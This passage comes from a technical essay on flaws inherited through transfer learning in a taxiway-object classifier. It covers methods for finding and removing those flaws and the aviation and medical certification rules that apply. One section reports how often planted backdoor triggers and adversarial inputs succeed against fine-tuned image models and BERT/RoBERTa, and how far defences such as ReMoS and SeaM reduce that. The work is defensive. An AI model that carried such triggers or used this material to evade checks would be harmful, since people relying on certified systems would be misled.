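A generic list won't include anything found only in the secret data, such as one picture agency's watermark. The manufacturer can ask the supplier specific questions about the data, or ask it to run the search. Methods that examine the network itself, such as *DORA*, which needs no data, can add candidates that nobody would have thought to ask about.

### Source pictures and internal units

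A quicker but cruder way to find candidates is to run source-task pictures through the adapted network. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures of each class, and the taxiway classifier has to label each one "sign", "vehicle" or "clear". If it labels 41 of the 50 fence pictures "vehicle", while the controls average 18, fences go on the candidate list. The method requires no drawing, and a graphics processor can run all 50,000 pictures in a few minutes.

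The results need sorting, since pictures of lorries should be classified as "vehicle". They also don't establish a fault, because a fence that fills the frame in bright daylight looks very different from a faint shadow on concrete, and the network may react to one and not the other. The method also can't show which part of a photograph caused the answer.

Engineers can also look for suspicious units directly. They run a large, varied set of public photographs through the adapted network and note the highest activity of each unit in the second-to-last layer. Then they do the same with the taxiway pictures. A unit that is nearly silent on taxiways but very active elsewhere is a candidate, and the last layer's weights show how much it could matter. If unit $k$ has activity $a_k$, it moves the score of "vehicle" relative to "clear" by

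$$a_k\,(w_{\text{vehicle},k} - w_{\text{clear},k})$$

Suppose the mesh unit's weights are 0.4 for "vehicle" and −0.2 for "clear". Its activity never exceeds 0.2 on taxiway pictures, so it raises the "vehicle" score relative to the "clear" score by at most 0.12, which multiplies the odds of "vehicle" against "clear" by at most about 1.13. On photographs of fences its activity reaches 10, which raises the relative score by 6 and multiplies the odds by about 400.

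This calculation takes little compute and works even when the pre-training data is secret. It misses features spread over many units, and it may miss a feature in an earlier layer that reaches the output through several units that each look harmless. It also fails if the public photographs don't contain the pattern.

### Choosing which pictures to label

All of these methods require someone to make or collect unusual pictures. A test aircraft's camera could record hundreds of thousands of ordinary pictures, but people would have to label them before they could be used as tests. *MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to choose which pictures to label when the network under test was fine-tuned.

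*MetaSel* trains a small extra network to estimate the probability that the fine-tuned network is wrong about a picture. Its inputs are the class scores of the source and fine-tuned networks, the difference between those scores, and whether the two networks assign the same label. It also uses ODIN scores, which estimate how closely a picture resembles each network's training data. People then label the pictures whose estimated probability of error is highest.

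Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested this on 68 fine-tuned image classifiers and compared it with ten other methods. Their measure was

$$\text{TRC} = \frac{\text{errors among the chosen pictures}}{\min(\text{number chosen},\ \text{all errors})}$$

If a classifier makes 400 errors on 10,000 pictures and the budget allows 100 labels, a selection method scores 1 if all 100 pictures it picks are errors. On networks fine-tuned for a medium change in the data, with budgets from 1% to 10% of the test set, *MetaSel* never scored below 0.61. On average, it closed 28% to 33% of the gap between the best rival and a perfect score. For example, if the best rival scored 0.70, closing a third of the gap would mean scoring 0.80.

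That usefully reduces the labelling needed, but the method is poorly suited to finding residual behaviour. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues assume that the fine-tuned network is more likely to be right where it agrees with its source model, but the two networks share any inherited reaction. They also expect fewer errors on pictures that are unfamiliar to the fine-tuned network but familiar to the source model than on pictures unfamiliar to both. A picture of a mesh shadow could easily fall into the first group. *MetaSel* learns from examples how much weight to give each clue, so this expectation doesn't fix its ranking, but none of those examples contain mesh.

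A more basic obstacle is that the taxiway classifier and its source model have different classes. In the experiments, source and target had the same classes, and the target pictures were source pictures with changes such as added noise or altered brightness. The ImageNet model produces 1,000 scores and the taxiway classifier three, so neither the difference in scores nor the agreement in labels has an obvious meaning. *MetaSel* also ranks only pictures that somebody has already collected, so it can't help if none of them shows a mesh shadow.

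A team could reverse the assumption and label the pictures that seem typical of the source model's training data but unusual for the adapted network's. This seems worth trying, but it would need its own evaluation.

### Resetting weights that the target task does not use

Residual behaviour can sometimes be removed without knowing what triggers it. In *ReMoS*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) try to keep only the weights that matter for the target task before fine-tuning starts. They borrow the idea from program slicing, which extracts only the statements of a program that can affect a chosen result.

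*ReMoS* runs the target pictures through the source model and counts how often the activity of each unit exceeds a threshold. A weight connects two units, and its coverage is the sum of their counts. The method then ranks all the weights by coverage and again by size, from lowest to highest, and gives each weight the score

$$\text{score} = \text{rank by coverage} - \text{rank by size}$$

It sets the weights with the lowest scores to zero and fine-tunes the whole network as usual. Among 100 weights, a large weight leading into the mesh detector might rank 5th by coverage and 95th by size. Subtracting the size rank from the coverage rank gives −90, so that weight is set to zero. A weight that helps to detect wheels might rank 90th and 60th, so it scores +30 and is kept. The size rank is subtracted because large weights carry more of what the source model learned.

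Zhang and colleagues tested *ReMoS* against planted triggers, as in the road-sign experiment, and against adversarial inputs, which an attacker uses the source model's weights to alter slightly so that they cause errors. They measured the share of both kinds of malicious input that the adapted network got wrong.

In image networks, triggers succeeded 73% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, and *ReMoS* cut that rate by 86%. It cut the success of the strongest adversarial inputs by more than 75%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 2%. The results for the language models BERT and RoBERTa, averaged here from the individual experiments, were weaker:

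| Defect | Success after ordinary fine-tuning | Success after *ReMoS* | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger planted through training data | 97% | 49% | 2.2 points |
| Trigger planted through the weights | 98% | 39% | 2.7 points |
| Adversarial rewording | 80% | 48% | 1.0 point |

The results varied widely around the averages. In one RoBERTa experiment the trigger's success rate fell only from 97% to 86%, and in another it fell from 94% to 18%. A developer using *ReMoS* would therefore still need to test the resulting model.

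One common defence, used as a comparison, fine-tunes the model and then prunes the smallest weights. With 80% of the weights pruned, adversarial inputs succeeded slightly more often than before and triggers still succeeded 63% of the time, so the defects evidently came from the larger weights.

Two other methods start the network from random weights and train it to imitate the source model's internal responses to the target pictures. In principle, the network should not learn any response that those pictures never trigger. Both methods were more accurate than plain training from scratch but less accurate than fine-tuning, and they did worse with the larger of the two image networks.

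### Searching for the weights to keep

A later method removes far more. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, describe SeaM, which searches for a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each to remove. The search minimises

$$O = L_{\text{ce}} + \alpha L_{\text{wr}}$$

where $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the classification loss on the target data and $L_{\text{wr}}$ is the fraction of weights kept. During the search the kept weights don't change, although a new output layer trains alongside the mask. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the setting used for transfer learning, removing a tenth of the weights pays off if it raises the loss by less than 0.05.

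The second term penalises every weight that is kept, so the search should remove features that the target task does not use, such as a detector that does nothing for the taxiway task. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. However, the search may well keep the detector if it responds faintly to baggage trailers and helps to recognise them.

Qi and colleagues compared SeaM with *ReMoS* on adversarial inputs, using the same five target datasets:

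| Method | ResNet-18: accuracy | ResNet-18: defects inherited | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: defects inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80% | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| *ReMoS* | 74% | 40% | 82% | 19% |
| SeaM | 79% | 19% | 84% | 14% |

SeaM removed about half the weights in both networks, compared with 10% and 3% for ReMoS. It reduced the average defect rate from 73% to 16%, a drop of 57 percentage points, or about 78% in relative terms. The abstract gives the percentage-point drop as "57% fewer defects".

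The 40% for *ReMoS* on ResNet-18 is much worse than the 15% that Zhang and colleagues had reported. Qi and colleagues traced the difference to Dropout, which the original experiments had used. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. With Dropout added, the rates on ResNet-18 fell to 44% for ordinary fine-tuning, 20% for *ReMoS* and 12% for SeaM. Dropout takes almost no extra computation, and on its own it lowered the rate nearly as much as *ReMoS* alone did.

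Neither study tested natural residual behaviour. An optimiser makes an adversarial input by searching the source model's weights for a weakness, whereas a fence shadow arises without any such search. The planted trigger is more like mesh, because it is a visible pattern that the target pictures lack, but someone put it there to cause errors. A modest experiment could run the mesh test of Salman and colleagues on networks before and after applying *ReMoS* or SeaM. The results would be much more relevant to the taxiway case.

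Cutting a trained network into parts may not fully separate its abilities. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) notes that modules extracted after training share many weights, because units in different layers are so interconnected. The weights that detect mesh may also help to detect the lattice frame behind a sign. If they do, no mask can remove one ability without weakening the other. A supplier could encourage separate modules while training the source model, but a manufacturer that downloads a finished network can't.

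### Removing a reaction that the search has found

Once the engineers know that mesh is the problem, they can address it more precisely by adding mesh to the target pictures equally in every class and fine-tuning all the weights. This approach worked for the yellow square but not for gender in faces.

They can also edit the network's internal values. Suppose that adding mesh changes the second-to-last layer, on average, in the direction $u$, scaled to length 1. Let $m$ be the average value of $u \cdot h(x)$ on ordinary taxiway pictures. Replacing $h(x)$ with

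$$h'(x) = h(x) - (u \cdot h(x) - m)\,u$$

fixes the value in that direction at $m$ for every picture. The last layer is linear, so the average effect of mesh on every class score becomes exactly zero for the pictures used to estimate $u$. The edit takes minutes and needs no retraining.

Mesh can still change the network's response to individual pictures, because it won't move all of them in quite the same direction. The edit also deletes anything useful in that direction, such as the faint response to slatted trailers, so the engineers would need to repeat the ordinary tests. They should also repeat the mesh test with fences and shadows they didn't use to find $u$, because the edit may have removed only the network's reaction to one drawing of a fence.

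### Containing the behaviour with a run-time monitor

A run-time monitor checks each input in service and rejects those on which the network may be unreliable. It leaves the residual behaviour in the network but is meant to prevent anyone from acting on the resulting output. A monitor that checks only the ODD's ranges would accept an image with the morning fence shadow.

Other monitors estimate whether the picture itself looks unfamiliar. ODIN, which *MetaSel* uses to choose tests, can also be used this way. It changes the pixels slightly, rescales the class scores, and treats a high probability for the top class as a sign that the picture is familiar.

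Monitors that rely on confidence can miss a residual reaction. Suppose that on an empty taxiway the classifier's score for "clear" is 2 higher than its score for "vehicle". Leaving "sign" aside, the network is 88% confident in the right answer. A strong mesh shadow then shifts the gap between the scores by 6, as in the earlier example, so "vehicle" leads by 4 and the network is 98% confident in the wrong answer. ODIN's adjustments may help, but ODIN works from the same class scores.

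Abbasishahkoo and colleagues follow the usual procedure for ODIN and set its threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. They use ODIN to select training data for *MetaSel* and don't report its detection or false-alarm rates as a monitor. The 5% of familiar inputs that fail would matter a great deal on an aircraft, because in 20 minutes of taxiing at one picture a second, the monitor would reject about 60 familiar pictures.

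Suppose the monitor also caught 90% of the mesh shadows that cause errors, and these shadows appeared in one picture in 100,000. In every 100,000 pictures, it would then wrongly reject about 5,000 ordinary ones and rightly reject an average of 0.9. Pilots would soon learn to ignore it. A looser threshold would reduce the false alarms, but more shadows would get through.

A monitor that detects heavy noise may miss a faint shadow, so a detection rate measured on other kinds of unfamiliar picture would be a poor guide to these numbers. The manufacturer can measure the rate on its own patterns by running the pictures from its search through the monitor.

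Another design monitors the network's units instead of its output. It records the highest activity of each unit on pictures from normal operation, then rejects any picture that exceeds one of these limits. It would catch the mesh shadow, which produces an activity of 10 against a limit of 0.2, even if nobody had thought to test for mesh. However, checking many units can cause many false alarms. If the limits come from 3,000 pictures, a similar new picture has a 1 in 3,001 chance of exceeding the limit for any given unit. ResNet-18 has 512 units in its second-to-last layer, so as many as 17% of ordinary pictures could exceed at least one limit. Setting the limits at several times the recorded maximum would avoid most of these alarms and still catch a jump from 0.2 to 10. It would not catch an unusual combination of activities that are each within their limits.

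### What do the options cost?

Training from scratch is the only option that rules out inheritance. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it also gave the lowest success rate for adversarial inputs, but its accuracy averaged only 58% of that of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found a smaller gap when they split ImageNet into groups of related classes. Networks trained from scratch on one group averaged 75.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the parts that SeaM extracted from a network trained on all of ImageNet.

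More data would narrow the gap. At 30 seconds each, 60,000 taxiway pictures would take one person 500 hours to label, and someone would first have to take them at many airports.

| Option | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search with source classes | At least 16 training runs, plus drawing and photographing patterns | Patterns nobody listed |
| Dropout during fine-tuning | Almost none | Much of the inherited behaviour |
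| *ReMoS* | A few minutes before fine-tuning, and about 3% of accuracy | Features that the target data also excites |
| SeaM | A search of a hundred or more rounds, and about 1 point of accuracy | Features that the target data also excites |
| Editing out a known direction | Minutes, plus repeated tests | Every other reaction |
| Run-time monitor | Computing on board, and rejected pictures in every flight | Inputs that look normal |
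| Training from scratch | Far more labelled data, or a large loss of accuracy | Reactions learned from the target data |

The taxiway manufacturer could try dropout and one of the weight-removal methods first, because they take little work. The search takes more work, but it is the only item in the table that would show whether those methods had worked on mesh. If the search found a strong reaction that remained after every attempt to remove it, the manufacturer could still collect more pictures and train from scratch. It would then have to run the same overlays on the new network, because a network can also learn shortcuts from 60,000 taxiway pictures.

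## What do safety rules ask of a reused network?

In aviation, the most direct rules on transfer learning are in the section on reuse in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, but EASA may still apply them in individual certification projects. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's AI rulemaking, also names Issue 02 as the basis for that work.

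The section covers companies that build somebody else's trained model into a system, and companies that want to reuse or change one of their own. It adds three objectives:

- RU-01: before building the model in, assess the impact of reusing it.
- RU-02: analyse the model's functions and confirm that they suit the new system's requirements and architecture.
- RU-03: analyse the functions that the new system will not use, and prepare to deactivate them.

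EASA wrote RU-02 and RU-03 for commercial off-the-shelf models, and then applied both to the source model in transfer learning. RU-01 covers any reused model. Applied to the taxiway classifier, its six considerations might produce answers like these:

| What to assess under RU-01 | Taxiway classifier |
|---|---|
| Intended behaviours | The source model names 1,000 kinds of object, and the new one needs three classes |
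| ODDs | The source model has no stated ODD to compare |
| Performance | Accuracy on ImageNet is poor evidence of accuracy on taxiways |
| Technical documentation | A research paper and some code, but probably no certification records |
| Licence | The terms for the weights may differ from those for the photographs |
| Development level | Depends on how much harm a wrong label could do |

A careful engineer would learn a lot from this exercise, particularly about the missing ODD and records. But EASA's stated concern about reuse is that a model trained for one task or ODD may be inaccurate or perform weakly in another, and the taxiway classifier does its new job very well. Of the three objectives, only RU-03 directly addresses what the source model can do beyond that job.

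### What can "deactivate" mean when functions share weights?

EASA's example for RU-03 is a company that uses only some functions of a complex off-the-shelf model. The objective makes sense if separate parts of the model perform those functions. For example, a supplier might sell a network with shared early layers and two sets of output layers, one for labelling objects and one for estimating their distance. A company that needs only the labels can delete the distance layers and confirm that the labels stay the same. The unused layers are similar to deactivated code in conventional software, which engineers must show cannot run by accident.

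The taxiway classifier's mesh detector is not a separate part of the network that can be deleted, and EASA does not explain how an applicant (a company seeking approval) should deactivate such a function. Many objectives in the concept paper come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a note on the evidence EASA expects, but RU-01, RU-02 and RU-03 do not. The applicant therefore has to propose a definition of "deactivate" and persuade the authority to accept it.

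The easiest interpretation is that the rules apply only to outputs. The manufacturer's engineers removed the 1,000-class output layer, so the classifier can no longer report a chain-link fence. They could describe this in a single page and claim to have deactivated every unused function, but the fence shadow would still cause a false alarm.

A stricter interpretation is that an unused feature must have no path to the output. For a single unit in the second-to-last layer, the engineers can achieve this exactly. They replace unit $k$'s three weights with their average:

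$$\bar w_k = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(w_{\text{sign},k} + w_{\text{vehicle},k} + w_{\text{clear},k})$$

With equal weights, the unit can no longer affect the label or the class probabilities. In the earlier example, the mesh unit's weights were 0.4 for "vehicle" and −0.2 for "clear". If the weight for "sign" is also −0.2, the average is zero. On a photograph of a fence, setting all three weights to zero removes the 6 points that the unit added to the "vehicle" score relative to the others. On ordinary taxiway pictures, where the unit's activity never exceeded 0.2, the change lowers the relative "vehicle" score by at most 0.12, so a label can change only if "vehicle" was ahead by less than 0.12.

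This argument is clear but covers only one unit. Mesh probably activates other units too, including some that the classifier needs, so the engineers would have to repeat the mesh test after the change.

The 0.12 also makes it debatable whether the mesh detector is an unused function. The detector helps a little in recognising baggage trailers, and recognising vehicles is a requirement. An applicant could argue that the detector is in use, so RU-03 does not apply to it. EASA sets no threshold for how much a feature must contribute before it counts as used. A more sensible test would be what the feature does across all the inputs the aircraft may meet, because the same feature can be slightly useful on trailers and harmful on fence shadows.

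Under a third interpretation, the applicant and the authority could agree that a function is inactive if the patterns that excite it change no class probability by more than, say, two percentage points. This suits neural networks better because it concerns behaviour rather than parts. A search based on the source classes would supply the evidence. But the claim would be weaker than the one an engineer can make about deactivated code, because it would hold only for the patterns tested.

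*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports a wider criticism of EASA's learning-assurance process, that applicants can verify some of its objectives only by experiment and others not at all. Applicants could not verify RU-03 if it meant proving that every unused function is off, but they can meet it by experiment if it means limiting the effect of known functions.

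### Which network should the analysis cover?

EASA applies RU-03 to the source model, but residual behaviour occurs in the adapted network. A list of the source model's features stays correct after fixed-feature transfer, but engineers would have to check it again after full fine-tuning.

In either case, they can't know how strongly a feature affects the labels until they have trained the new output layer. The most useful approach is probably to list the unused features of the source model, then measure their effects in the adapted network. An analysis of the source model alone could satisfy the wording of RU-03 without examining the network that will fly.

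Even the list is unrealistic for a general language model, because nobody knows everything such a model can do. The next company's fine-tuning may also undo a supplier's attempt to deactivate an ability, as Sasaki and colleagues found with a medical model.

### How much do the rules cover the source data?

EASA has stricter requirements for transfer learning than for using a finished off-the-shelf model. A company that uses a finished model needs to prepare only a test dataset, and it can rely on the supplier's documentation for several training objectives if the documentation is good enough. A company that adapts a source model must carry out the data-management process for its own datasets, with one possible exemption, and meet all 15 main learning objectives.

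For the taxiway classifier, these objectives clearly cover the 6,000 taxiway pictures, but it is much less clear that they cover ImageNet. EASA lists data quality among the general challenges of reuse, and it asks applicants to pay specific attention to the source model's version, documentation and quality assurance. But its transfer-learning guidance has no separate objective for the source model's training data. An applicant could therefore record exactly which model file it downloaded without knowing which photographs the model was trained on.

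EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, writes that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". For an adapted network, that data and learning process must include pre-training. EASA also suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected and labelled their datasets. An authority could ask the taxiway manufacturer this about ImageNet, and the manufacturer could at least provide the list of classes. If the supplier's data were secret, the manufacturer might be unable to answer.

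When a company needs to raise an existing model to a stricter development level, the concept paper allows it to produce the missing development records by reverse engineering. This can work for a design description, which engineers can reconstruct from the finished product, but they can't recover a million training photographs from a network's weights. They can search the weights for features, but this is a different kind of evidence and will be incomplete.

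EASA's approach to the ODD also has a gap. In transfer learning, it asks applicants to pay special attention to ODD parameters that are new or different from those of the original model. A team following this advice would look for what the taxiway has that the source task lacked, such as wet concrete or motion blur. It would miss the mesh problem, because fences were part of the source task and the new ODD does not mention them. Checking for things in the source task that are missing from the new ODD would take little extra work, and is more likely to reveal residual behaviour.

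### Taking the classifier to another airport

EASA's section on reuse also covers models that an authority has already approved. One of its examples, which it calls a "change of installation", is a function approved for one airport that now needs approval for another. The fence shadow caused a false alarm in nearly the same situation.

For this kind of change, EASA expects the boundaries of the ODD to vary but expects no new parameters. That is reasonable if the second airport is merely darker or foggier, but not if it has a perimeter fence beside the taxiway, because the engineers then need to discover that the ODD is missing a parameter.

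Meeting other objectives could still reveal the fault. The manufacturer has to collect data to cover the changed ODD, evaluate the model again and reassess the ODD. If one picture in 50 at the smaller airport shows a mesh shadow, a random sample of 500 pictures would contain about ten. The classifier would mislabel about nine of them, and somebody would probably notice that they all contained a fence. But if the photographer worked only around midday, the sample might contain no long shadows, and in that case the classifier would pass.

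The manufacturer may not have to go through this process, because its ODD specifies illumination, visibility, ground condition, speed and blur, but not the airport. If the original approval covers every taxiway within those ranges, it already includes the smaller airport, and using the classifier there is not a change. An approval limited to named airports would require more repeated assessments, but would give the manufacturer more chances to find mesh before an aircraft encounters it.

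EASA treats a change of function more thoroughly. Its example is a company that wants to use a model approved for detecting aircraft to detect drones. In that case, nearly all the learning-assurance objectives apply again, although the company may still use evidence from the first project.

### What has changed since Issue 02?

EASA began to turn its guidance into formal rules on 10 November 2025, when it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, as a draft for public comment. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the draft covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to adapt the general framework to particular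 areas of aviation. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists NPA 2025-07 among the agency's recent work but does not list a second proposal.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also now covers advanced automation, where a person may be absent during the operation. EASA calls it the final concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

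For reused models, the most relevant change may be a limit on where companies can use them. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, describes a cautious allowance for off-the-shelf models, including large language models, under strict limits on how critical the application can be. Such a limit would reduce the harm an unknown function could cause, without requiring anyone to find the function. Because the post is a blogger's summary, it is weak evidence of the exact conditions, and it does not mention fine-tuned models separately.

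The same summary describes the ODD as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. Engineers can't show which requirement led to a given output, so they show that the output occurred under the conditions they had declared. This substitute fails for the fence shadow, because the classifier would have been working within its declared conditions when it raised the false alarm.

mefby also describes a proposal to let a system that demonstrably improves overall safety qualify for an assurance level one step lower, within firm limits. This could be fair to a pre-trained network that makes far fewer mistakes than the alternative. But a lower level normally means less verification, so the taxiway classifier could earn the reduction through its general features and then receive less scrutiny of its mesh detector.

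### The industry standard

The aviation industry is writing its own standard for machine learning. The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have worked on it through a joint committee since 2019 and are publishing it as both ARP6983 and ED-324. One of the committee's chairs is Fateh Kaakai, whose work with colleagues on ODDs supplied the definitions of outliers and novelties.

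Publication of the standard has been delayed. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*, an August 2025 presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, gave a target of June 2026. The committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot at the time. In October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A document with supporting information is due in June 2027.

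The presentation does not mention pre-trained models or transfer learning. The standard's first edition covers supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, which would include the taxiway classifier. It applies only up to level C, the middle of the five safety levels. If the hazard assessment assigns the network's function a higher level, the company cannot use the standard.

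Whether the taxiway classifier qualifies therefore depends on what the aircraft does with its output. If the label "vehicle" only prompts a pilot to look outside, a false alarm is a nuisance, and the pilot may also spot a vehicle that the classifier misses. If the aircraft taxis by itself and keeps moving when the label is "clear", a wrong label could cause a collision. The hazard assessment is the same whether the wrong label comes from ImageNet, the taxiway pictures or a faulty camera, so the limit is useful even against residual behaviour that nobody has discovered.

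SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based, and they treat a machine learning system as safe if it meets performance thresholds with an acceptable level of error. This can work for errors common enough to measure, but the taxiway classifier could comfortably meet such a threshold and still have a fault that recurs every clear morning at the same airport.

They also intend to limit unintended behaviour at system level. For the taxiway, the manufacturer might require a radar to confirm any vehicle before the aircraft brakes automatically. A shadow returns no radar echo, so this would prevent many false stops whatever the network had inherited. If mesh pushed the network towards "clear" when a vehicle was present, the radar would help only if it could also stop the aircraft on its own. A second image classifier adapted from the same source model would be a weaker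 check than the radar.

### American regulators and other fields

Unlike EASA, the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general standards. It began formal work on machine learning in about 2022, and its 2024 roadmap concentrates on the evidence needed for particular uses. When a novel design raises unusual questions, the FAA and the applicant can settle them through an issue paper, which records each question and its resolution. A taxiway manufacturer might therefore have to agree with the FAA on the evidence for its source model within its own project.

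That lets the FAA ask better questions than a general rule would require. An official who knew about the mesh experiments could ask for the same test on the taxiway classifier. But the outcome also depends heavily on which officials are involved. If they adopt the narrow definition of unintended behaviour that Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute to the FAA, they may not ask about the fence shadow.

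NASA is more restrictive in its guidance for software projects. It recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved risk controls and a documented safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough). The guidance explicitly covers fine-tuned models and models with downloadable weights. A team could still use a pre-trained network in a safety-critical role, but an unexplained source model would be an obvious weakness in its safety case.

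In IEC 62304, a standard for medical-device software, "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) includes generally available software that was not developed for the medical device, as well as older software without adequate development records. A company that built an X-ray classifier on a public ImageNet network would probably have to treat at least the source model as SOUP.

For higher-risk software, the company has to specify what it needs the component to do, identify the exact version, and check the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could endanger a patient. These steps suit an ordinary software library. If a library miscalculates dates in leap years, users report the fault, the supplier lists it, and the company can check whether its device is affected.

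Suppliers' fault lists are less useful for the units that Bykov and colleagues found in their X-ray network, which still responded to writing after fine-tuning. A supplier would have no reason to list a text detector as a fault, since recognising text is harmless or even useful in a general image model. It becomes a fault only if writing on an X-ray changes the diagnosis, and the supplier does not know that anyone will use the model for X-rays. The company has also changed the model by fine-tuning it, so the supplier's list no longer describes the version in the device. The company would have to search for inherited reactions itself.
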